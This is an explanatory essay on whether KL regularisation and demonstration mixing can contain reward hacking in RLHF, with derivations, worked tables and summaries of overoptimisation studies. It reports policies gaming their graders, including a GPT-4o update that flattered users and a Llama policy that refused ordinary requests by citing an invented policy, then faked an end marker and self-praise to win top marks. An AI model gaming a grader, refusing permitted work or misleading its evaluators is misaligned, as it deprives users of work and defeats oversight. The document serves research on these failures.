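# Whether regularisation toward a reference policy can stay adequate for more capable AI systems

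## Reference policies, imperfect rewards and the argument to be tested

Regularisation toward a reference policy is a technique for training an AI system on a reward that its designers do not fully trust. Training raises the system's score but penalises it when its behaviour drifts from that of an earlier, more familiar system or from a collection of human examples. Chatbot developers came to rely on the technique when they began training language models on human ratings. Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a penalty of this kind as part of most such training as of 2026. It is less clear whether staying close to familiar behaviour is still a sufficient safeguard once systems can do useful things that no familiar system, and perhaps no human, would do.

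### Policies, rewards and distance

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every text it could produce and answers by sampling one. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a verifiable reward instead, an automatic check that runs tests or compares the output with a known answer.

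Regularisation keeps the policy being trained close to a fixed reference policy. The reference is usually the model after it has learned to follow instructions but before reinforcement learning, though developers can also use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Such a model already writes fluently, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes it as a prior over reasonable responses.

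The true reward measures what the designers want. They can seldom write it down, so they train the system to maximise a proxy reward, which is an imperfect substitute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic controller whose designers want traffic to flow and reward the mean speed of the vehicles. That mean can rise when cars block the on-ramps of a motorway. The paper also uses a toy grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes. The proxy reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and one square holds a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. A hack is an output or action that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward.

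The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a book on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is put on it for control. The popular version, which Lambert credits to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, the true reward usually rises with the proxy at first, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Further gains in proxy reward past that turning point are called overoptimisation. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh ones. An overoptimised model may score better on fresh prompts too, but the score no longer tracks the true reward.

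To keep a policy close to a reference, one needs a measure of closeness. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) · log [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

The sum runs over all outputs y. Each output has a ratio, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference, and the divergence is the average log of this ratio over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new policy always gives one answer, and the reference gives that answer one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence is not a true distance, since swapping the two policies changes the result.

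KL regularisation is appealing for safety because it strongly penalises making rare outputs much more likely. Raising an action's probability from 0.4 to 0.5, and scaling down the others in proportion, gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Raising it from one in a million to 0.1 is almost the same change in probability but gives about 1.06 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) cite this property in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to explain why designers prefer KL to measures based only on differences between probabilities.

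### The penalised objective and its solution

For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r is the proxy reward, E is the average over the policy's own outputs, and β (beta) sets the price of each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy has a simple form:

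policy*(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Write r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β) and merge it with the logarithm inside the KL term. The objective then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(policy ‖ policy*)

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, reaching zero only when the two policies are identical. So the maximum is at policy*.

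Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this solution a "reward-tilted reference". It multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the output's proxy reward. With a large β, the factors are all close to one and the policy stays close to the reference. As β goes to zero, the probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward among those the reference can produce. An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero at every β. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also note that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect, so the penalty helps preserve the variety of a model's answers. Actual training algorithms only approximate the solution.

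Designers have three main ways to use a reference or to improve it.

KL anchoring either subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, or caps that divergence at a fixed budget. Lambert recounts that the earliest RLHF work on language models combined the two by setting a target divergence and using a controller that raised β when the divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell short.

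Demonstration mixing adds an imitation loss on human examples to the reinforcement-learning objective, so each update also makes human-written text more probable. OpenAI used a similar method to reverse InstructGPT's drops in performance on public language benchmarks, adding a term for the log-probability of documents from the pretraining corpus.

Data cleaning removes errors from preference labels, demonstrations, test cases or graders before training. Korbak and colleagues compile agreement rates from early RLHF projects, which range from 63 to 77 per cent among annotators or between annotators and researchers. At these rates, many labels could be wrong even if some of the disagreement reflects differences of taste.

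### A worked example

Suppose for some prompt the reference policy can give only three answers. An ordinary answer has probability 0.90, and its true and proxy rewards are both 0. A good answer has probability 0.09, and its rewards are both 1. A hack has probability 0.01, a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2. The formula for the best policy then gives the following values.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
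|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (the reference) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.21 |
| 0.455 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | −0.70 | 3.67 |
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4.61 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table as β falls. The true reward rises from 0.08 to a peak of about 0.144 near β = 0.83, then falls, reaching zero near β = 0.455 and tending to −1.

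Under the reference policy, the good answer is nine times as likely as the hack. The hack scores one point more on the proxy, so its odds relative to the good answer are multiplied by exp(1/β), which grows as β falls. At β = 0.455 this factor is nine, so the two answers are equally likely and their contributions to the expected true reward cancel. As β falls towards this value, both answers become more likely at the expense of the ordinary answer. The good answer gains more at first because it started with a higher probability.

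Goodhart's "statistical regularity" corresponds exactly here to the covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy, which is the rate at which expected true reward changes as 1/β increases. The covariance is 0.061 under the reference policy, so the proxy is a decent guide to true reward there. It falls to zero at the turning point, after which higher proxy reward tends to go with lower true reward.

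Real training runs have the same general shape, and their measured turning points depend on the reward model. In the example, the turning point would come later if the hack were rarer, and there would be less to gain before it if good answers were rarer.

### What "adequate" could mean

A designer who calls regularisation adequate may mean that it lets training go further before the true reward starts to fall. The designer may instead mean that it keeps harm below some limit, however long training runs. A more ambitious claim is that it lets useful capability and the true reward keep increasing as systems and training methods become stronger.

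In the example, regularisation can bound the harm while giving up most of the achievable true reward. Holding β at 1 keeps the hack at 6 per cent even if the optimiser is perfect, and the true reward is about 0.14. No choice of β raises the true reward above 0.144, although a policy that always gave the good answer would earn 1. Not training past the reference at all would bound the harm more tightly but gain nothing. Delaying the point at which true reward starts to fall does not limit the damage after that point.

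### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a reference for more capable systems has this structure:

1. Rewards have errors that optimisation finds.
2. Regularisation limits the damage only by limiting distance from the reference.
3. The useful behaviour of more capable systems lies further from any human-generated reference.
4. A constraint loose enough to reach that behaviour no longer excludes the hacks.

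If all four premises hold, the designers of a sufficiently capable system must choose between a constraint that withholds the useful behaviour and one that permits the hacks. A better β or more demonstrations would only shift the point at which they face this choice. Data cleaning also affects premise 1, since it leaves fewer errors in the reward for the policy to find. The argument concerns whether useful capability can keep growing under regularisation. Regularisation may still delay the turning point, and a tight constraint may still bound the harm while withholding some useful behaviour.

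On premise 1, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) starts from the observation that RLHF learns its reward from data, so the reward always has some error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a reward given by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. Where the developers had no reliable reward signal, they created supervised data with human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

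The failure can reach the public, as it did in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that validated almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert, drawing on OpenAI's account, says in *Lecture 9* that a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the primary rewards. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests had preferred it, though expert testers had remarked that it "felt off".

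*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the same premise. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits goes into specifying that proxy. Under a companion theorem, however, for any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy yields better than present-day performance, provided that the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Both results depend on capability, so the argument concerns future systems more than present ones.

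Premise 2 follows from the form of the solution, in which a hack and a good answer differ only in their proxy reward, which is in doubt, and their probability under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues note that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference remain very unlikely, but that the method "limits the upside of RL" because it gives up the optimal policies. How much upside is lost depends on the quality of the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that a KL penalty can produce a high-performing policy from a flawed reward when the reference already performs well enough.

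Support for premise 3 comes mostly from people who want to move away from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating humans probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies lie beyond existing human data. Their example is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs created by human mathematicians, and its reinforcement-learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more. Silver and Sutton discuss sources of training data but do not measure KL divergence, so it is an inference that moving beyond human data means moving far from the reference policy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training reasoning models, addresses distance from the reference more directly. It removes the KL term on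 the ground that a model can diverge significantly from its starting point as it learns to reason at length.

For premise 4, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out the dilemma in small simulated environments. A tight penalty limits performance by keeping the policy close to a mediocre reference, while a loose one lets the policy exploit mistakes in the reward. Where no good reference exists, they think no β is likely to bring performance near the optimum under any of the divergence measures they consider.

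The three-answer example shows the same dilemma. A policy that always gives the good answer lies log(1/0.09), or about 2.41 nats, from the reference. A budget of exactly that size allows this ideal policy, but training maximises the proxy, and the policy with the highest proxy reward within the budget gives the hack about 58 per cent of the time. Its expected true reward is about −0.31, which is lower than the reference's.

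## What a KL penalty does to the point where true performance turns down

The turning point in the three-answer example is easy to calculate because the example states the true reward of every answer. To find the point where true performance turns down in real training, researchers need a substitute for the true reward that they can consult hundreds of thousands of times, and human raters are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, introduced such a substitute, and several later studies copy its design.

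### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model, whose scores stand in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model, setting the average gold reward under the reference policy to zero.

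They optimised in two ways. The first, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's parameters. Its KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000. The second, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy in many small steps.

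One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a small proxy of 12 million parameters was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, which scored far above the sponge on the proxy but had a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward slightly above the sponge's. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

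### The two formulas and their turning points

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold reward. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

R = d · (a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning that

R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a governs the early climb and b the later fall. The constant b is unrelated to the penalty weight β. The team found both formulas by trying different shapes. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the reference, where it implies an infinite slope.

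Each turning point lies where the derivative of R with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). The gold reward returns to zero, the reference's own level, at d = a/b. This is twice the value of d at the peak and, because KL is d², four times the KL there.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where a − b·log d − b = 0, which gives d = exp(a/b − 1) and a peak height of b · exp(a/b − 1). The gold reward returns to zero when log d = a/b. At that point, d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

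The constants drop out if one measures d as a multiple x of its value at the turning point, and R as a share of the peak gain. The curve is then 2x − x² for best-of-n and x · (1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, which gives these values:

| KL, as a multiple of the turning-point KL | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
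| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 | −1.95 | 0 |
| 16 | −8 | −1.55 |

Both curves are flat near the top, so a designer who misjudges the turning-point KL by a factor of two in either direction still keeps at least 83 per cent of the available gain. Larger overshoots lose much more, and the policies in the last row perform well below the reference policy.

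The right-hand column falls more gently, but reinforcement learning also increases d more easily than best-of-n does. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. At that rate, a run whose true performance peaks after 1,000 steps falls back to the reference's level after about 2,700. Best-of-n needs a much larger increase in samples to fall that far. If its true performance peaks at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, it returns to the reference's level at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples.

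A better proxy delays the turning point, and the formulas suggest that the delay is much larger in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. If an improved reward model raises the ratio a/b from 2 to 3, the turning point moves from 1 nat to 2.25 nats for best-of-n, and from about 7.4 nats to about 55 for reinforcement learning. These ratios are only illustrative, but in the actual runs b fell smoothly as the proxies grew, and a stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. More comparison data also raised the gold reward.

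Gao and colleagues also discuss which errors cause the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for noise. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, only half of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. Such noise slows the rise in true reward but can never reverse it, though this guarantee doesn't extend to noise with heavier tails. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy moving to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length when it no longer adds anything.

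### What the penalty changed

None of these runs used a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2B parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and plotted gold reward against KL. A heavier penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same as without a penalty. They concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping, meaning that a designer could have got the same gold reward by ending an unpenalised run sooner.

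Part of this is expected from the exact solution of the penalised objective. For a given reference and proxy, each β has one best policy, and these policies trace a single curve of true reward against KL as β varies. Changing β can therefore only move a fully trained policy along that curve. Unpenalised runs stopped early could still have followed a lower curve, because only the exact solutions earn the most proxy reward possible at each KL. Gao and colleagues found that penalised runs did earn more proxy reward at a given KL but not measurably more gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

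They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO also discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the original reference. In these runs, this seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. A penalty might show more benefit with an algorithm that doesn't limit policy changes in this way.

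If the early-stopping reading is right, a penalty still has practical value because it can hold a policy near a chosen distance from the reference without anyone having to pick the moment to stop. But the designer has to know which distance to choose, and β sets it only indirectly. The penalty weighs divergence against proxy reward, so at the same β a policy will move further for a hack with a higher proxy reward. In the three-answer example, the best β, 0.83, kept the policy 0.21 nats from the reference. If the hack's proxy reward had been 4 instead of 2, the same β would have let the policy move 1.70 nats and give the hack 51 per cent of the time. A cap on the KL divergence avoids this problem, though someone still has to choose the cap.

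### Penalty sweeps since 2022

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that marked answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on its marks and used them in place of the proxy reward model. In one set of runs, the judges gave a mark without writing out reasoning. Larger judges of this kind delayed the hacking and led to a higher peak, but by the end of training every policy was hacking severely, and most had reached full marks from the judge used to train them.

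The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, which has 14B parameters, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold marks showed similar hacking at every weight, so none of these penalties was enough to prevent it in this setup. Liu and colleagues regard this as consistent with the earlier OpenAI result, but their experiment tests something narrower. They plot gold marks over training and give no KL distances, so readers cannot check whether the runs share a single curve of gold reward against KL.

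A rough calculation suggests why. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard deviation of one. Under the exact solution with β = 0.1, the heaviest penalty in the sweep, a reward one standard deviation higher than another answer's multiplies an answer's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even this penalty would therefore let the policy adopt answers that were very rare under the reference. A much larger weight might have stopped the hacking, but it would also have kept the policy close to where it began.

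In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give an example in which keeping the policy close to the reference limits its peak performance. They trained models to write stories with online DPO, a method in which the current policy writes two stories, a judge picks the better one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the reference. The weight β again controls how strongly the policy is kept near the reference. Their gold model was a 32B judge trained on votes for stories posted on Reddit, and they converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, as used in chess. Of the five values of β they tested, from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest gave the highest gold rating. The peak rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, while the recorded KL at those peaks rose from about 0.06 to about 0.89 nats.

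The KL penalty looks harmful in this sweep because gold ratings were still improving over the observed range, and a strong penalty only held the policy on the rising part of the curve. This is consistent with the early-stopping interpretation but doesn't confirm it. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL records and decline to draw a precise curve of gold reward against KL.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a result that favours the penalty. It compares ordinary KL-penalised RLHF with a method that has no reference policy and instead rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the policy moved away from the reference at first and then drifted only slowly, and training remained stable. On a model of 2.8B parameters, the reference-free method overoptimised rapidly at higher learning rates. The experimenters had to use very low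 rates, and severe overoptimisation occurred even then.

The experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they compare different things. Gao and colleagues compared penalised and unpenalised policies at the same KL and found no difference. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares them over a training run, where a penalty helps because it keeps the policy closer to the reference. Both findings hold if the penalty only slows the policy's movement away from the reference. Liu and colleagues may have found no benefit because their penalty was too weak for the strength of the optimisation, and Raychev and colleagues found that a penalty did harm because theirs took effect before there was any decline to prevent.

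### Finding the turning point in advance

Limiting optimisation helps only if the designer knows roughly where to stop. Stopping when the gold reward dips would suit the smooth rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' averages, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports best-of-n curves that would defeat this procedure. In some cases, the true reward fell from the first increase in n, so the best amount of optimisation was none. In others, it fell or stayed flat over small and moderate values of n and then rose suddenly, so a designer who stopped at the first dip would have missed the later gain.

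A judge's accuracy on a test set is not a reliable guide either. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet policies trained against them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those policies also lost more of their rating after the peak, 130 points on average compared with 60 for policies trained against the direct judges. In one run with a reasoning judge, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. A judge's errors on ordinary stories seem to be a poor predictor of its errors on the stories a policy learns to write when trained against it.

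Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, try to derive a suitable KL budget from the amount of preference data. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, as they assume, no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average true reward by more than σ·√(2K). This would explain why gold reward at first climbs roughly with the square root of KL. The amount of data also limits the gain. If the proxy is trained on M comparisons, and each possible answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, the gain cannot exceed σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), however large the KL budget.

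The two limits meet when K is about log(pM). Beyond that point, a larger budget guarantees no further gain and leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors. On this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, and a developer must square the number of relevant comparisons to double the budget.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They measured the height of the peak, so the rule for the budget still depends on the theory. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers according to the exact solution, so it remains an open question whether policies trained step by step follow the same rule.

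All of these methods depend on a gold model that can recognise bad outputs, and Liu and colleagues found one that could not. When they trained policies against judges that reason before marking, the gold marks rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast, and showed no turning point. Reading the outputs, the team found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing an invented usage policy. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended and added an assessment praising the refusal. It refused a request for an essay on habits that lead to success in this way, and gpt-oss-120b gave it 9 out of 9. The same policy won about 90 per cent of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1.

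These runs had no KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would have blocked the trick. But they show that the turning point in the gold reward can be unrelated to the turning point in usefulness. Gao and colleagues had listed the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their design.

### Policy size and capability

A KL budget found by experiment on one model would be more useful if it also suited the next, more capable one. Gao and colleagues' results are encouraging evidence that it might. They optimised policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same proxy reward models, one with 12M parameters and one with 3B. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

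The team had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They suggest it did not because, on the Bayesian reading, a larger policy is mainly a better model of human demonstrations and so supplies a better prior for the same evidence. They advise caution about extrapolating from their results because they tried only two policy sizes and neither policy was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

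By contrast, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that in some reinforcement-learning environments, behaviour shifted suddenly as agents became more capable. Both findings can be true, because two policies that differ fivefold in size may both be above or both be below the capability level at which behaviour shifts.

The closest recent test is by Raychev and colleagues, who trained policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters against 4B judges. With judges that answered directly, larger policies earned higher gold ratings. With reasoning judges, the two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about 460 steps, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy also reached the highest peak, so greater capability raised the best result and made the decline start earlier.

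One would expect this pattern if more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but it does not overturn the earlier result. Raychev and colleagues located the peaks by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues located theirs by KL. If the 8B policy moved further from its reference with each step, it could have peaked at the same KL as the others. In the OpenAI runs the larger policy moved less per step, but the training algorithm was different. Raychev and colleagues also ran each combination of policy and judge only once. Their gold model misses some flaws too. In one of the highly rated runs, 94 per cent of the stories shared the same opening line.

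*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports KL for three sizes of one model family, Pythia. Under the reference-free method, the 1B and 6.9B models drifted steadily away from the reference without immediate collapse, while the 2.8B model overoptimised severely at similar distances. The tolerable KL therefore varied between models but did not rise or fall consistently with size. This is evidence against reusing one model's KL budget for another, whether larger or smaller.

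Other evidence covers how much models hack, but not where true performance turns down. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests whether a model can predict what an automatic grader will accept and explain how to exploit the difference between the grader and the real goal. In one environment, hacking appeared only in models that had developed this ability. The study's hacking score was 0.48 for a 7B model and 0.65 for a 14B model, and the score for understanding the grader rose from 0.62 to 0.78. This looks more like the threshold that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt described than like the OpenAI runs, where size made little difference. A policy cannot deliberately exploit some flaws until it understands the grader, and the 2022 policies may have been too weak to do so.

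However, the starting policy alone does not determine when true performance turns down. In the three-answer example, a rarer hack means a later turning point. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will become dominant in a training run, did not find this pattern. Some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to become dominated by hacking, while others that rarely hacked at first found an exploit and quickly came to use it more. The same initial policy could also reach this point at very different times under different training recipes. *SimHack* therefore treats the onset as a probability distribution that depends on the whole recipe. A developer who changes the model, the judge or the algorithm would have to measure the turning point again. The largest policies in the two studies that compare gold-reward peaks across sizes had only 6 and 8 billion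 parameters.

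## Mixing human demonstrations into training

A KL penalty measures a policy against another model, whereas demonstration mixing measures it against examples of what people did. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] + γ · E_demo[log policy(y)]

The left-hand average is over the policy's own outputs, and the right-hand average is over the demonstrations. The weight γ (gamma) sets the strength of imitation. A log-probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective heavily penalises a policy that can no longer produce something the demonstrators produced.

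### The opposite direction of KL

The imitation term equals −KL(demonstrations ‖ policy), minus a constant that training cannot change. Maximising it therefore minimises a KL divergence, but with the distributions in the opposite order from the usual penalty. The usual penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference), averages over what the policy does, so it penalises behaviour that would be rare under the reference. Because KL(demonstrations ‖ policy) averages over what people did, it penalises the policy for being unlikely to do the same. Lambert calls the usual penalty "mode-seeking" and the imitation loss "mass-covering".

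The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters most for a hack that appears in no demonstration. Suppose a policy hacks half the time and otherwise answers exactly as the demonstrators do. It gives each human answer half the probability that the demonstrators give it, so KL(demonstrations ‖ policy) is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy hacks 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is still only 2.3 nats. KL(policy ‖ demonstrations) is infinite for both policies, because the demonstrators never hack.

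The best policy under the mixed objective follows from a short argument. Shifting a little probability onto an output y gains r(y) from the reward and γ · demo(y)/policy(y) from the imitation term. At the optimum, this total must be the same for every output the policy uses. Call the common value λ. Each demonstrated output then has probability

policy(y) = γ · demo(y) / (λ − r(y))

The imitation term adds nothing for a hack that nobody demonstrated, so the hack's total is just its proxy reward. If that reward is the highest available and γ is small enough, λ equals that reward, and the hack gets all the probability not assigned to the demonstrated outputs.

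In the three-answer example, suppose demonstrators give the ordinary answer 90 per cent of the time, the good answer 10 per cent, and never the hack.

| γ | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.35 |
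| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 1.80 | −0.87 |

Above γ = 1.82, the imitation loss keeps the hack's probability at zero, and the true reward peaks at 0.18, slightly higher than any KL penalty achieved. Below that value, the hack's probability rises quickly. The threshold also depends on the hack's proxy reward. If that reward were 4 instead of 2, the hack's probability at γ = 1.82 would be 53 per cent.

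This calculation does not depend on the hack's probability under the reference policy. A KL penalty penalises hacks more heavily the rarer they are under that policy, whereas the imitation loss treats a one-in-a-trillion hack like a common one. In practice, rarity still gives some protection during training, because a policy that never samples a hack has no chance to learn it. But that protection comes from the starting policy and the limits of the search rather than from the imitation loss.

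### InstructGPT's pretraining term

InstructGPT's pretraining term, the best-known early use of a mixed objective, was meant to recover lost skills. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes γ as the strength of this pretraining loss, and setting γ to zero gives ordinary PPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that the versions with and without the term both clearly outperformed GPT-3.

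The mass-covering direction suits this purpose because it directly penalises a policy that has lost the ability to continue ordinary web text. However, the documents do not demonstrate how to answer the training prompts, so a policy could keep predicting the documents well while reward hacking on those prompts. The KL penalty remained the only term that penalised such departures from the reference policy.

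### Imitation as a guard against an uncertain reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a stronger reason to imitate. They study learning from a fixed set of human comparisons, which leaves the reward of many possible answers uncertain. Their algorithm looks for the policy that does best against an adversary, which chooses a reward function to make the policy look as poor as possible relative to a baseline but is penalised for any misfit with the comparisons. The adversary has little freedom to lower the reward where the comparisons show which answers are better, but elsewhere it can assign a low reward with almost no penalty, so the policy has no reason to gamble on answers whose reward is uncertain.

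This two-player problem reduces to an imitation loss. Under suitable conditions, one can swap the order in which the policy and the adversary choose. The policy's part is then the ordinary KL-penalised problem, whose best value is β · log Z. Subtracting the reward of a baseline answer leaves β · log Z − r(answer), and by the formula for the reward-tilted reference this equals

−β · log [ policy(answer) / reference(answer) ]

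The reference is fixed, so training can change only the −β · log policy(answer) part, which is an imitation loss on the baseline answers. The misfit term becomes the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu, Lu and colleagues used the preferred answers in the comparison data as the baseline in their experiments.

They illustrate the effect with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it reaches its minimum once b's probability is zero, even if half the probability goes to c. Adding an imitation loss on a prevents this by putting all the probability on a.

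The DPO loss neither rewards nor penalises c, so any amount of imitation is enough to remove it. Imitation failed to remove the hack above because the fixed proxy gives the hack 2 points, and imitation has to outweigh that incentive. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the common practice of adding an imitation loss to reinforcement learning on a fixed, mistaken reward.

The theorem guarantees that the learned policy's true reward falls short of a chosen competitor's by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in true reward determines the odds of preferring one answer, and that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the family of rewards considered. The data must also cover the competitor, and the policies can use only outputs that the reference can produce. The practical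 version also requires the family of rewards to be compact and suitably convex.

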